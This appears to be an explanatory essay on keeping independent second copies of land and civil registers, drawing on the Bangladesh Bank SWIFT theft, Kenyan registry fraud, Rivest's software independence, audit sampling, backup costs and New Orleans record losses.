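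On the evening of Thursday 4 February 2016, the attackers used a SWIFT operator's stolen login to send 35 payment orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept its dollars. A researcher at the security company BAE told Reuters that their malware could delete outgoing orders from the bank's database, intercept incoming confirmations and change the balances in the logs (Fortune, 2016). The malware also interfered with the printouts because, BAE's researchers explained, a printed confirmation could still reveal the theft after the database had been altered (CIO, *Bangladesh Bank attackers used custom malware that hijacked SWIFT software*).

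On Friday morning, the start of the weekend in Bangladesh, staff found the printer tray empty. The printer often failed, so the duty manager, Zubair Bin Huda, asked colleagues to fix it and left at about 11:15. Bloomberg's *Empty Printer Tray Among Missed Cues Cited in Bangladesh Hack* reports that another official, Mizanur Rahman Bhuiyan, said he had never read the messages on the screen in eight years in the department. He said he would have found nothing there anyway, because the hackers had deleted the logs. Staff did not manage to print the messages manually until around 12:30 on Saturday. The messages included queries from New York about 46 payment orders, according to Huda's police complaint, described in Insurance Journal (2016).

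The theft combined two harms that registries face. The payment orders were false entries made through the normal channel with a valid login, and the deletions were silent alterations that hid them. The printouts did not help detect either, because the hackers controlled the computer that sent data to the printer.

The New York Fed's books were an independent record that showed the payments all along, as double-entry bookkeeping between banks should ensure. Bangladesh Bank couldn't get at those books because its usual channel to the New York Fed was the hacked SWIFT system. Staff sent emails to an address that nobody read at weekends, and their calls and fax also went unanswered, according to a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer. By the time the New York Fed alerted the other banks, four days after the theft began, $81 million had reached the Philippines, and most of it was beyond recovery.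 A misspelt name had saved another $20 million. The New York Fed stopped the remaining payments largely because some addresses contained the word "Jupiter", which was also the name of a ship under US sanctions. It has since set up a 24-hour hotline for its roughly 250 account holders.

The empty printer tray was good evidence that something was wrong, but staff had learned to ignore it because the printer failed so often. Registry staff could likewise learn to ignore a missing nightly copy if it regularly arrives late. Large banks use software that matches each confirmation to a payment order and raises an alert at once if the two disagree, according to Bloomberg. This is much better than a printer, but if the matching software runs on the same network as the payment system, an intruder may be able to disable both.

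US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over the theft and other attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. Investigators in Bangladesh have still not submitted their report, and in November 2026 they missed the deadline for the hundredth time, according to bdnews24 (2026), a Bangladeshi news site.

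### Kenya's missing files

Paper gives much weaker protection when one office holds the only copy and some of its staff are corrupt. An audit of Nairobi's central land registry found some 10,000 supposedly missing files that ministry staff had hidden, Mbaka reports in *10,000 missing files found at lands headquarters in Nairobi*. Hiding a file takes no skill and, unlike altering one, leaves no scraped paper or mismatched ink. Kenya's Auditor-General reported that even the title deeds for the land under the president's office are missing from the registry, according to Mwanaspoti's *Ruto’s office land title missing from official records*.

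In *Choi & 3 others v Goldstein Group Services Limited & 2 others* (2025), a Nairobi court case published by Kenya Law, rival claimants held separate titles to the same three parcels in the suburb of Loresho. The plaintiffs traced their titles to land that the government had allotted in the 1990s. Goldstein, a company with titles issued in 2012 and 2013, had merged the parcels into one and mortgaged it to a bank. The Chief Land Registrar, whose office should have known which titles were real, at first supported the company, but by the end the registrar's own evidence favoured the plaintiffs.

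Under Kenyan law, an owner whose title is challenged must show how it came about, and a certificate alone isn't enough. The judge therefore compared papers that different offices had produced at different times, such as allotment letters, payment records, survey plans and registry entries. The plaintiffs' papers had oddities, including a stamp that read "reconds", but their reference numbers and dates were consistent. The company could not explain why the title to one parcel had appeared 17 years after surveyors measured the land, and the correspondence file for that parcel was missing. The judge found forged or unauthorised signatures in the merger papers, cancelled the company's titles and declared the bank's mortgage void. The case was on the court's 2014 list, and the judgment came in October 2025.

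The judge had no second copy of the register, but the other offices' records served a similar purpose because their staff had made them separately, at the time, for their own use. Without the missing file, though, it is hard to tell whether a clerk acted on forged papers or made up the title without any.

Forgers also want the paper itself. In September 2024 thieves stole sheets of the security paper on which Kenya prints its title deeds. The ministry said the sheets were worthless until a registrar had filled in, stamped and signed them, but suspected that "corrupt cartels" planned to make fake titles, according to The Star's *State blames corrupt cartels as 367 title deeds go missing* (2024). A blank sheet proves nothing to a buyer who checks the register, but the buyer can't do that if the file has disappeared.

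According to Mwananchi, the US Trade Representative's office has reported that rogue brokers work with some officials to sell land twice or to sell land that does not exist. Kenya's government has responded by digitising. In *Ombudsman Calls for Urgent Reforms in Land Administration* (2025), Kenya's ombudsman, the Commission on Administrative Justice, blames incomplete digitisation for delays and continuing opportunities for corruption. The ombudsman had received 392 complaints about the lands department since 2019, but most concerned delay and unresponsive officials, and few alleged corruption.

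Kenya's Lands Ministry plans to rebuild missing registers after a notice that gives anyone 60 days to object, according to Radio Generation's *Lands Ministry to rebuild missing property records in Nairobi, Nakuru*. The notice, like San Francisco's newspaper notices after the 1906 fire, may not reach an owner who lives elsewhere. A copy of the register held by a court would let the ministry check a claim before accepting it.

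### Most known frauds are false entries

Nearly all of the recorded fraud in England and Wales went through the application process. This includes the 86 fraudulent applications that HM Land Registry caught in 2024-25 and the forged transfer that led to the largest fraud payment in 2025-26. The fraudster sentenced in April 2025, whose activities affected 29 applications in London and the South East, also used ordinary applications. A second copy of the register would have shown the true owners of those properties, but the owners were already known. Investigators had to find out that the applications didn't come from them.

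These numbers exaggerate the difference, because false entries are much easier to discover. The victim of a false entry eventually notices it, and the application offers a lead to the culprit. A deleted mortgage may go unnoticed for ten years. HM Land Registry counts fraudulent applications, so its figures would miss an alteration made without one. There is good evidence that false entries cause most known fraud, but it doesn't show how many silent alterations there are.

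Even if cheaper AI forgeries add to the false entries, second copies are worth having for the frauds that the current figures would miss.

### An idea from voting machines

Election officials have faced a similar problem with electronic voting. If a touch-screen machine stores votes only in its memory, nobody can check whether its count is accurate, because a recount would read the same memory. Inspecting the machine can't confirm its accuracy either, because finding every error in complex software is practically impossible.

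Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack of the US standards body NIST proposed a test for voting systems called software independence in their 2006 draft *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*. A system passes if any change in the result caused by an undetected software fault can still be detected.

Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, suggests testing a voting system by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all its software. The system fails if the adversary could then change the result without fear of detection. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner would pass, because officials can recount them. He therefore advises us to "verify the election results, not the voting system".

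Rivest calls a system strongly software independent if officials can both detect an error and correct the result without holding the election again, and weakly software independent if they can only detect the error.

Under this test, a register would be software independent if no hidden fault or malicious change in its software could undetectably alter the record of who owns what. A register that met the strong form would also let staff correct the entry without asking owners to prove their titles again.

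| Second record | Exposes a later change to an old entry? | Exposes an entry that the software wrote wrongly from the start? | Lets staff correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tapes or printouts of the database | Yes | No | Yes, for old entries |
| Published root hash | Yes | No | No |
| French birth act, read by the father and signed | Yes | Yes, if he reads it carefully | Yes |
| Application files kept off the registry's network | Yes | Yes | Yes |
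| Automatic printouts like Bangladesh Bank's | Only if the printer is still honest | No | Only if the printer is still honest |

Tapes and hashes catch less than one might expect because they are made from data the software has already processed. If a faulty program, or an AI agent that misreads a form, enters £24,000 for a mortgage of £240,000, the tape and the hash will reflect the wrong figure. Only a record made before the data reached the software can reveal the error. For the Leeds house, that would be the mortgage deed the building society submitted.

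Rivest counts a voting system as software independent if its records make an audit possible, even if nobody carries one out, though he thinks officials should always do one. The standard for a registry should be stricter and require the audit. Voters and candidates pay attention on election night, but a corrupted register can go unnoticed for years if nobody compares it with the backup tape.

The analogy with elections has two limits. Software independence covers faults in the software, but an impostor with a forged passport can succeed even when the software works correctly. Changing an election's result also usually requires altering many votes, so a modest sample of ballots will often reveal the fraud. Stealing a house requires changing only one entry, which a similar sample of the register could easily miss.

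### How many titles an auditor would have to compare

If intruders have altered a share f of the titles, then a title picked at random is sound with probability 1 − f. If an auditor picks n titles, all of them are sound with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. So:

chance of finding at least one altered title = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Suppose an intruder has altered 1,000 of the 27 million titles in England and Wales, or one in 27,000. If an auditor checks n titles at random and a fraction f have been altered, the chance of missing them all is (1 − f)ⁿ. When f is small, this falls to 5% at about n = 3/f, so a 95% chance of finding at least one altered title requires checking about 81,000. Comparing each with a copy made before the alteration, at five minutes a title, would take 6,750 hours, or about a year's work for four people.

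The formula treats each pick as independent, which is close enough while the sample is a small part of the register. When only a few titles have changed, it is more accurate to use the share of the register that the auditor checks, s, and the number of altered titles, k:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Altered titles | Titles to compare for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
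| 27,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1,000 | About 81,000 |
| 100 | About 800,000 |
| 10 | About 7 million |
| 1 | About 25.7 million |

Sampling is therefore a good defence against mass corruption but will almost certainly miss a targeted theft. If somebody has altered only Aziz's title, a sample of 81,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it.

An old digital copy saves the auditor much work, because a computer can list every title that differs and people need to check only those. HM Land Registry makes 4.2 million updates a year, so a copy one month old would differ from the current register in roughly 350,000 titles. If an intruder had made 1,000 of those changes, or about one in 350, checking some 1,050 of the differences against their applications would give the same 95% chance. This would take about 90 hours instead of 6,750.

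These calculations assume that the auditor recognises an altered title on seeing it. An auditor who overlooks half of the altered titles would need twice the sample. The selection must also be unpredictable. If the registry's software chooses the titles, an intruder can make it leave out the altered ones, so the auditor might do better to choose them by rolling dice.

Even a very large sample contains few false entries. If five forged applications a year succeed among 4.6 million, an auditor would have to investigate about 2 million, and telephone the supposed seller in each, to have a 95% chance of finding one. It makes more sense to alert the owner about every application.

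Catching a silent alteration to a single title requires either comparing the whole register with a second copy or relying on someone who cares about that title to check it. HM Land Registry's email alerts don't help, because the intruder made no application. Aziz would have to compare the register with the official copy he received when he bought the house. Few people will ever do that unprompted, though a lender could check automatically every night with Merkle proofs.

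### Who should run the comparison

Under Rivest's test, a fault counts as detected if anyone except the adversary can detect it. An intruder who controls the registry's network also controls any comparison of copies that runs on it, and can feed the comparison two altered copies or make it report a match. Bangladesh Bank's printer was a check that ran on a network an intruder controlled.

A more sophisticated program could pass an honest inspection. Rivest makes this point about testing voting machines on election day, where malicious code might detect a test and work correctly until it ended. Registry software could likewise show the true entry to an auditor who logs in with an auditor's account, and a false one to a buyer's solicitor. The auditor should therefore order official copies through ordinary customer accounts. A sample of 81,000 would be only 0.4% of the 19.5 million copies the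 registry issues in a year, so the software could not easily distinguish the auditor's requests from other customers'.

Having a second supplier build a parallel system on the same network wouldn't be enough. Rivest considered a similar proposal for elections and doubted that it would work, partly because it is difficult to get several suppliers to build matching systems. An AI model that checks another model's entries has the same limitation, so somebody still has to be able to open and check the records without relying on either model.

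The registry's own staff shouldn't have sole charge of the comparison either, even on disconnected machines. In The Hague and Nairobi, insiders altered documents and hid files, for opposite reasons. *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, from a NIST working group, cites a definition of an audit as checking that records from "different processes" agree. Records that the same official can change don't really come from different processes. The medieval English court is still a good model. A court or a national audit office could receive a copy of the register and the application files every month and keep the old copies. It could then compare them on its own machines, using logins that nobody at the registry has.

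The auditor also needs a way to reach somebody who can act. Suppose the audit office finds on a Saturday that the building society's mortgage has vanished from the Leeds title, with no application on file. It should warn the registrar and the building society by phone, because an intruder may be reading the registry's email. For that it needs numbers that somebody answers at weekends. It also needs the legal power to have the title frozen until they have looked at the mortgage deed.

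## What a second record costs and how it fails

An audit office that checks the register every month needs someone to make a copy, store it and keep it readable for years. Opponents say that such copies cost too much and that people neglect them. Price lists largely settle the question of cost. Much of the evidence on neglect comes from New Orleans, which lost the use of its land records twice in about five years.

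### Printing, filming or taping 27 million titles

If each title filled three single-sided sheets, a full print of a register the size of the one for England and Wales would need 81 million sheets. At a tenth of a millimetre each, they would fill about 8 kilometres of shelf. If the registry reprinted the whole title after each change and kept the old sheets, 4.6 million changes a year would add 13.8 million sheets and 1.4 kilometres of shelf annually.

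Prices published by American archives give a rough idea of the cost. Alaska State Archives' *Fee Schedule* lists 20 cents for a black-and-white page, though bulk printing should cost much less than this counter price. Arizona Historical Society's *Imaging Services Price List* (2024) lists $125 to put up to 2,500 digital images on a roll of 16mm film, or 5 cents a page for a full roll. For storage, Arizona State Library, Archives, and Public Records' *Storage Pricing (FY 2026)* lists 38 cents a month for a cubic foot of boxes and $1.50 in a climate-controlled vault. A standard box takes up 1.2 cubic feet, and if it holds 2,500 sheets, one roll of film can replace it. About a hundred rolls fit in a cubic foot.

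The write-once tape figures assume $150 for an 18-terabyte cartridge and $10,000 for two drives. At 50 kilobytes per page image, the register takes up about 4 terabytes, so the registry can write a complete new copy to a fresh cartridge every week. In the table, the paper is stored in the ordinary warehouse and the film and tape are stored in the vault.

| | Paper | Microfilm | Write-once tape |
|---|---|---|---|
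| First full copy | $16.2 million | $4.05 million | $150 |
| Updates each year | $2.8 million | $0.7 million | $7,800 |
| Storage in the first year | $177,000 | $5,800 | About $10 |
| Total over ten years | About $47 million | About $11 million | About $90,000 |

The figure for paper depends heavily on the printing price. At 3 cents a page, ten years of paper would cost about $10 million, slightly less than film. Film prices vary too. The Louisiana Secretary of State's *Microfilm* lists 7 cents an image for filming paper, which includes storing the original reel and sending a duplicate to the agency. A registry wouldn't need to print digital records before filming them. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *Imaging and Microfilm Operations* describes a machine that writes digital images straight to film.

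The table leaves out labour, which adds significantly to the cost of paper and tape. If a clerk needs one minute to put each changed title in the right folder, 4.6 million changes take about 77,000 hours, or 45 people working all year. At $60,000 each, they would cost $2.7 million a year. Tape needs fewer people, but they cost far more than the cartridges. Five engineers paid $100,000 a year to make the copies, guard them and rehearse restorations would bring the ten-year total to about $5 million.

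These sums also cover only the register's entries. The application files, which can be used to find entries that the software got wrong from the start, are much bulkier. At 30 pages a title, they would fill 81 kilometres of shelf on paper, and the first film copy would cost about $40 million. The images would still fit on three cartridges.

### What a week-old copy is missing

HM Land Registry receives about 18,000 applications every working day. If it makes a copy once a week, a disaster just before the next copy loses about 90,000 of them, and a disaster at a random moment loses half that on average:

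average loss = applications per day × working days between copies ÷ 2

A weekly copy therefore loses 45,000 applications on average and a nightly copy 9,000. A film made once a year would be missing about 2.3 million changes on average, so film can serve only as a long-term record alongside a more recent copy. After the 2025 attack in Slovakia, the land registry reopened its ownership records on a website that it updated every 24 hours, according to *Land-registry Services with Updated Data to Be Restored on Friday*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR.

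A separate log of recent applications closes most of the gap. The registry restores the last weekly copy, then processes everything in the log in order of arrival. According to HM Land Registry, 98% of applications to update the register arrive digitally, so software could send a duplicate of each to a machine that accepts only additions. That machine would need its own logins. Without a log, the registry would have to ask thousands of law firms to resend their applications, and would have trouble proving which of two rival claims to a house arrived first.

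However often the registry copies the register, the copy also leaves out applications that are still waiting. HM Land Registry registers nearly half of applications within a week, but others wait for months, and the registry considered it a success when 95% of each major type were less than nine months old. Buyers whose applications are waiting have paid for their homes, but their names are not yet in the register or any copy of it, so the registry has to copy the pending applications as well.

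### The backup that reported success

On 25 October 2010 two servers failed in New Orleans, and the city lost its computer records of property sales and mortgages. A contractor, i365, had run the backups since August 2009 and deleted old copies every 30 days. In July 2010 the court that ran the computers installed a software update from i365 and received a message that the installation had worked. The installation had failed, and i365 made no proper backups from then on, according to The Times-Picayune's *Real Estate Computer Crash Brings Industry to its Knees* (2010). Davis (2011) writes that a judge later told the city council that the court was getting reports of successful backups up to the day of the crash.

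The 30-day deletions had removed the last good copies by September, before anyone knew that anything was wrong. A restore test every two weeks would have exposed the failure while a good copy still existed, but a yearly test would probably have come too late. The interval between restore tests should be shorter than the time an office keeps each copy.

Staff recovered sale records up to March 2009 and mortgage records up to August 2009. For the rest they had a complete paper copy of nearly 180,000 documents, but the index had been in the lost databases, so hardly anyone could find anything in it. Title insurers hesitated to cover sales, which fell from 751 in September to 485 in the month after the crash.

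The system's anti-tampering software slowed the recovery. It was meant to stop anyone from adding a document retroactively, and technicians needed nearly a month to get round it. A registry that installs such protection also needs an emergency procedure for lifting it, preferably one that requires two people from different institutions.

By early December 58 people were working on the recovery, according to the American Land Title Association's bulletin *Efforts to Recover Lost Data in New Orleans Continues* (2010). The court then hired more than 100 temporary staff and spent about $300,000 re-entering more than 150,000 mortgage records, about $2 each. The clerk had first reported 60,000 missing sale records and later cut the figure to about 35,000, according to AP's *Orleans Clerk*, so for weeks the office did not know how much it had lost.

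### Wet paper and misplaced tapes

At the council hearing on the crash, Councilwoman Jackie Clarkson joked that the city should have kept up the old record books, "Because obviously they don't fail." But they had failed five years earlier, in 2005, when a sewer backed up into a courthouse basement during Hurricane Katrina. It soaked several million pages of land records, some from the early 18th century, according to Insurance Journal. Most of them dried out in 18 refrigerated trucks under armed guard, Inman News' *Katrina recovery good bad and alligators* (2005) reports. Meanwhile, one large estate agency could not close any sales in the city, so it leased houses to buyers with an option to purchase within a year.

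Film fails less noticeably. Older acetate film breaks down chemically and gives off a smell of vinegar, and heat and damp speed this up. Modern polyester film lasts much longer. The climate-controlled vault costs four times as much per cubic foot as the warehouse, but film takes up so little room that storing even 32,400 rolls there would cost less than $6,000 a year.

Katrina also cut the courts off from their digital copies. ABA Journal's *What Katrina Can Teach Lawyers About Disaster Preparedness* reports that Judge Madeleine Landrieu found the missing backup tapes for civil case records while looking for a new house, when the person showing her one mentioned a relative who worked where the tapes were stored. Printing a list of where every copy is and giving it to several people would cost almost nothing.

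Offices also lose knowledge of an old system as staff leave. Slovakia's land offices lose 10% to 15% of their staff a year, according to the Supreme Audit Office of the Slovak Republic's *Land registry deposits delayed* (2025). At 12% a year, only about 28% of the people who had worked with a system would still be there ten years after its replacement, and some of the most experienced would be the first to retire.

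### Which copy prevails

New Orleans had further trouble with its land records in 2014, when searches began to produce errors while the clerk was replacing the old computer system. In Stewart's *Bulletin* (2014), the title insurer told its Louisiana offices to search both systems until the clerk decided that the new one worked. If a mortgage appeared in only one of them, a careful insurer had to treat it as real. Two days after that notice, the clerk's office adopted an index in parts. The separate mortgage and conveyance indexes end on 14 February 2014, and the third part is a unified index, according to Orleans Civil Clerk's *Land Records Division*. The cut-off date is crude, but it shows searchers which index to use.

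Legal systems handle conflicts between copies differently. In England and Wales the register is conclusive, so an old backup has no force of its own and can only help persuade a court or the registrar to correct the entry. This is clear enough when a forger has changed one title, but it is less clear what happens to a buyer registered on Tuesday if the database fails on Wednesday and staff restore the previous Friday's copy, which lacks the buyer's entry.

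When a Louisiana court clerk certifies a preserved copy of a record, courts must accept it as prima facie proof of the record's contents, meaning it stands unless someone disproves it, according to Counsel Stack's *Photostatic, photographic, microfilm, or other photographic or electronic copies*, a text of the statute. North Carolina goes a little further and lets film replace the original. Rules like these suit deeds recording, where a copy only has to prove what a document said. Louisiana also makes clerks keep a "locally available" backup of any original they destroy. A local backup is convenient for searchers, but one flood could destroy it along with the office's other records.

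In French communes that still make two originals of the civil register, both have equal rank, so neither automatically takes precedence if they differ. A judge has to order the correction, though a prosecutor or registrar can do so if the mistake is only clerical. This is slow, but few enough birth records are disputed each year for people to examine each one. An attack that altered thousands of land titles would overwhelm such a procedure. A land registry could agree in advance that if the live register differs from the last isolated copy and no application explains the difference, the older entry stands and the property cannot be sold until a court rules.

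### Records that drift apart

Without regular comparison, two records of the same facts diverge even if nobody attacks them. Slovakia's finance ministry keeps a central register of more than 74,000 state-owned buildings and plots, separate from the land register. *Fragmented data prevents the state from managing its property efficiently* (Supreme Audit Office of the Slovak Republic, 2026) reports that one in five has no link to the land register. For those properties, about 15,000 in all, an official has to check by hand whether the two records agree. Nobody designed the central register as a fallback, but a fallback copy without shared identifiers would have the same problem.

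Corrections cause a subtler kind of drift. In 1989, French courts stopped adding later notes to their copies of birth acts, so those copies can still show a marriage that ended long ago. Write-once storage makes this worse, because nobody can correct it until the lock expires. If a court orders a registry to remove a woman's address because her former husband is looking for her, staff can delete it from the live system, but it remains on every tape in the vault. If the registry restores one of those tapes, the address comes back.

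The simplest remedy is a separate list of corrections and erasures, which staff apply again after every restoration. A stronger one is to encrypt each person's record with its own key before copying it, so that destroying the key makes the record unreadable in every copy. But the registry must protect its list of keys as carefully as the register, because losing the list would make all the encrypted records unreadable. It also can't keep the keys on write-once storage, because it could then never destroy one. The State Archives of North Carolina warns that keeping backups longer than the records themselves may expose an office to unnecessary risk.

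### More places to steal from

A second copy also gives thieves a second target, and it can be lost in transit. In October 2007 Britain's tax authority posted two discs with the child benefit records of 25 million people to the National Audit Office. The discs, which were password-protected but not encrypted, never arrived. A monthly delivery of the land register to an auditor would carry the same risk unless the registry encrypted each copy and sent the key separately.

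The harm from a stolen copy depends largely on the register. According to HM Land Registry, the land register for England and Wales has been open to the public since 1990, so a stolen copy would reveal little that a buyer could not already look up, though having it in bulk would help a fraudster choose targets. Bank ledgers are private. Civil registers can reveal adoptions and parentage, and under a hostile government they can endanger lives, as the Dutch population register did. Paper and film copies are the hardest to keep confidential, because anyone who gets into the vault can read them without a password.

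### How AI lowers the price

Retyping 27 million titles from paper would cost $54 million at the $2 a record that New Orleans paid. Scanning is much cheaper. The Arizona Historical Society charges 8 cents to scan a page and 2 cents for text recognition, so 81 million sheets would cost $8.1 million. The difficult step left is sorting the text into names, dates, prices and mortgages, which language models have become good at.

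The best evidence on the labour involved comes from the register of local land charges, which HM Land Registry is assembling from the records of 331 local authorities. Staff used to transcribe many of these records by hand, at 3 to 10 minutes a charge, according to GDS Geospatial's *Local land charges delivering the geospatial way* (2022), a British government blog post. With about 50,000 charges per authority, that is 2,500 to 8,300 hours each. For the London Borough of Newham, the registry expected to need 20 people for three months, or about 260 person-weeks. With its AI tool, four people did the work in four weeks, or 16 person-weeks, according to HM Land Registry's *Transforming local land charges migrations with AI* (2026).

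The tool combines text recognition with a language model and several smaller models built for the job. It took more than five years to develop, and early versions needed new code for each authority, so the Newham figures leave out a large fixed cost. A country with one small register might not recover that cost. The whole project is still slow despite the savings. By March 2026 the registry had moved more than 9 million of some 25 million charges, and it has postponed completion to the end of the 2028–29 financial year to put quality ahead of speed.

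Every batch of Newham's data passed the quality checks first time. HM Land Registry says that mistakes such as reading the letter O as a zero are "a thing of the past", and that strict controls stop the tool from inventing entries or copying in stray text such as on-screen menus. It doesn't give an error rate. Even if an inspector examines 300 records and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 500 mistakes in an authority with 50,000 charges.

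The type of mistake matters as much as the number of mistakes. Older text recognition tends to make obvious errors, such as a zero in the middle of a surname. A language model is more likely to replace a smudged name or date with a plausible one, such as "Platt" for "Pratt" or "1981" for "1987", and a reader who sees only the result has no reason to doubt it. A registry rebuilding from paper could run two different models and have a person check every disagreement. Both models could still misread a smudge the same way, so staff should also check a random sample against the paper, and the registry should keep the paper afterwards.

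Even a perfect transcription keeps the mistakes in the original, and GDS Geospatial reports high levels of duplication and error in the authorities' records. Newham was also an easier case than many archives, because its data was text. In March 2026 the team was still looking for ways to process handwriting and poor scans, which are common in the old deeds and birth registers most likely to exist only on paper.

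### What a lost register would cost

The National Land Survey of Finland's *Study: a cyberattack on property data could cause extensive damage* describes who would suffer if Finland lost access to data on its 2.85 million properties. Banks would suspend lending until they could get reliable information again, and estate agents would lose business as a result. Energy companies would halt construction, forest owners could not sell, and a long disruption could even stop waste collection. The announcement of the study gives no total in euros. It lists three kinds of preparation: prevention, a plan for communicating during a disruption, and other ways of sharing the information, which include a fallback copy.

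A paper copy could replace only a small part of the Finnish register's normal service. The register answered 300 million digital queries in 2025 and issued 1.83 million extracts, according to the National Land Survey of Finland's *The use of Finnish property data is growing rapidly*. If a clerk with a paper register took five minutes over each extract, about 90 people could keep up. Answering the queries would take thousands of people, but many queries come from banks updating their records on collateral, and those can wait a few weeks.

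The value of the transactions an outage delays is a poor measure of the damage. Eleven days after an attack on Cyprus's land registry portal on 8 March 2023, Ρουγκάλας (2023) reported that it had delayed transactions worth an estimated €150 million. Most of that money was delayed rather than lost, and at 5% interest, delaying all of it for eleven days would cost about €226,000. The real cost was probably higher, because delays cause some sales to fall through. In New Orleans, buyers lost mortgage rates they had locked in for 30 days.

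Losing the register for good would cost far more. Suppose that re-establishing ownership cost £100 a title, which is cheap for legal work. For England and Wales that comes to £2.7 billion. A copy that prevents this loss pays for itself if:

yearly chance of losing the register and its ordinary backups > yearly cost of the copy ÷ £2.7 billion

At $1.30 to the pound, tape and its five engineers cost about £0.4 million a year. Tape is worth buying if such a loss would otherwise happen more than once in about 7,000 years. Paper at the counter price, with its filing clerks, costs about £5.7 million a year, or 1% of the registry's income, and is worth buying if the loss would otherwise happen more than once in about 470 years. Nobody knows the true chance of such a loss, but a cautious estimate would easily justify the tape.

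Paper looks like much worse value once the registry has the tape, because the paper would then be needed only if the register, the connected backups and every tape in the vault failed together. A war or a fault in the tapes' encryption could cause that. Filming the register every few years would protect against the same disasters for much less than £5.7 million a year.

Staffing and outdated systems may limit a second record more than money does. The Slovak auditors found that land offices were working with twelve unconnected and outdated systems. Staff had to print each electronic application to process it, and offices missed the legal deadline in 116,000 cases in 2022, or 30% of the total. Unfilled specialist posts rose from 8 in 2021 to 47 in 2023. When attackers encrypted the registry's data in January 2025, the press speculated that the state might have to fall back on printed records,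 according to CIJ Europe. In that case, the printed applications might have been useful. But an office in that condition would struggle to look after a second record properly. The auditors recommended better equipment, simpler systems and higher pay for the staff who process applications, and these changes would probably protect the office more than a second record would.
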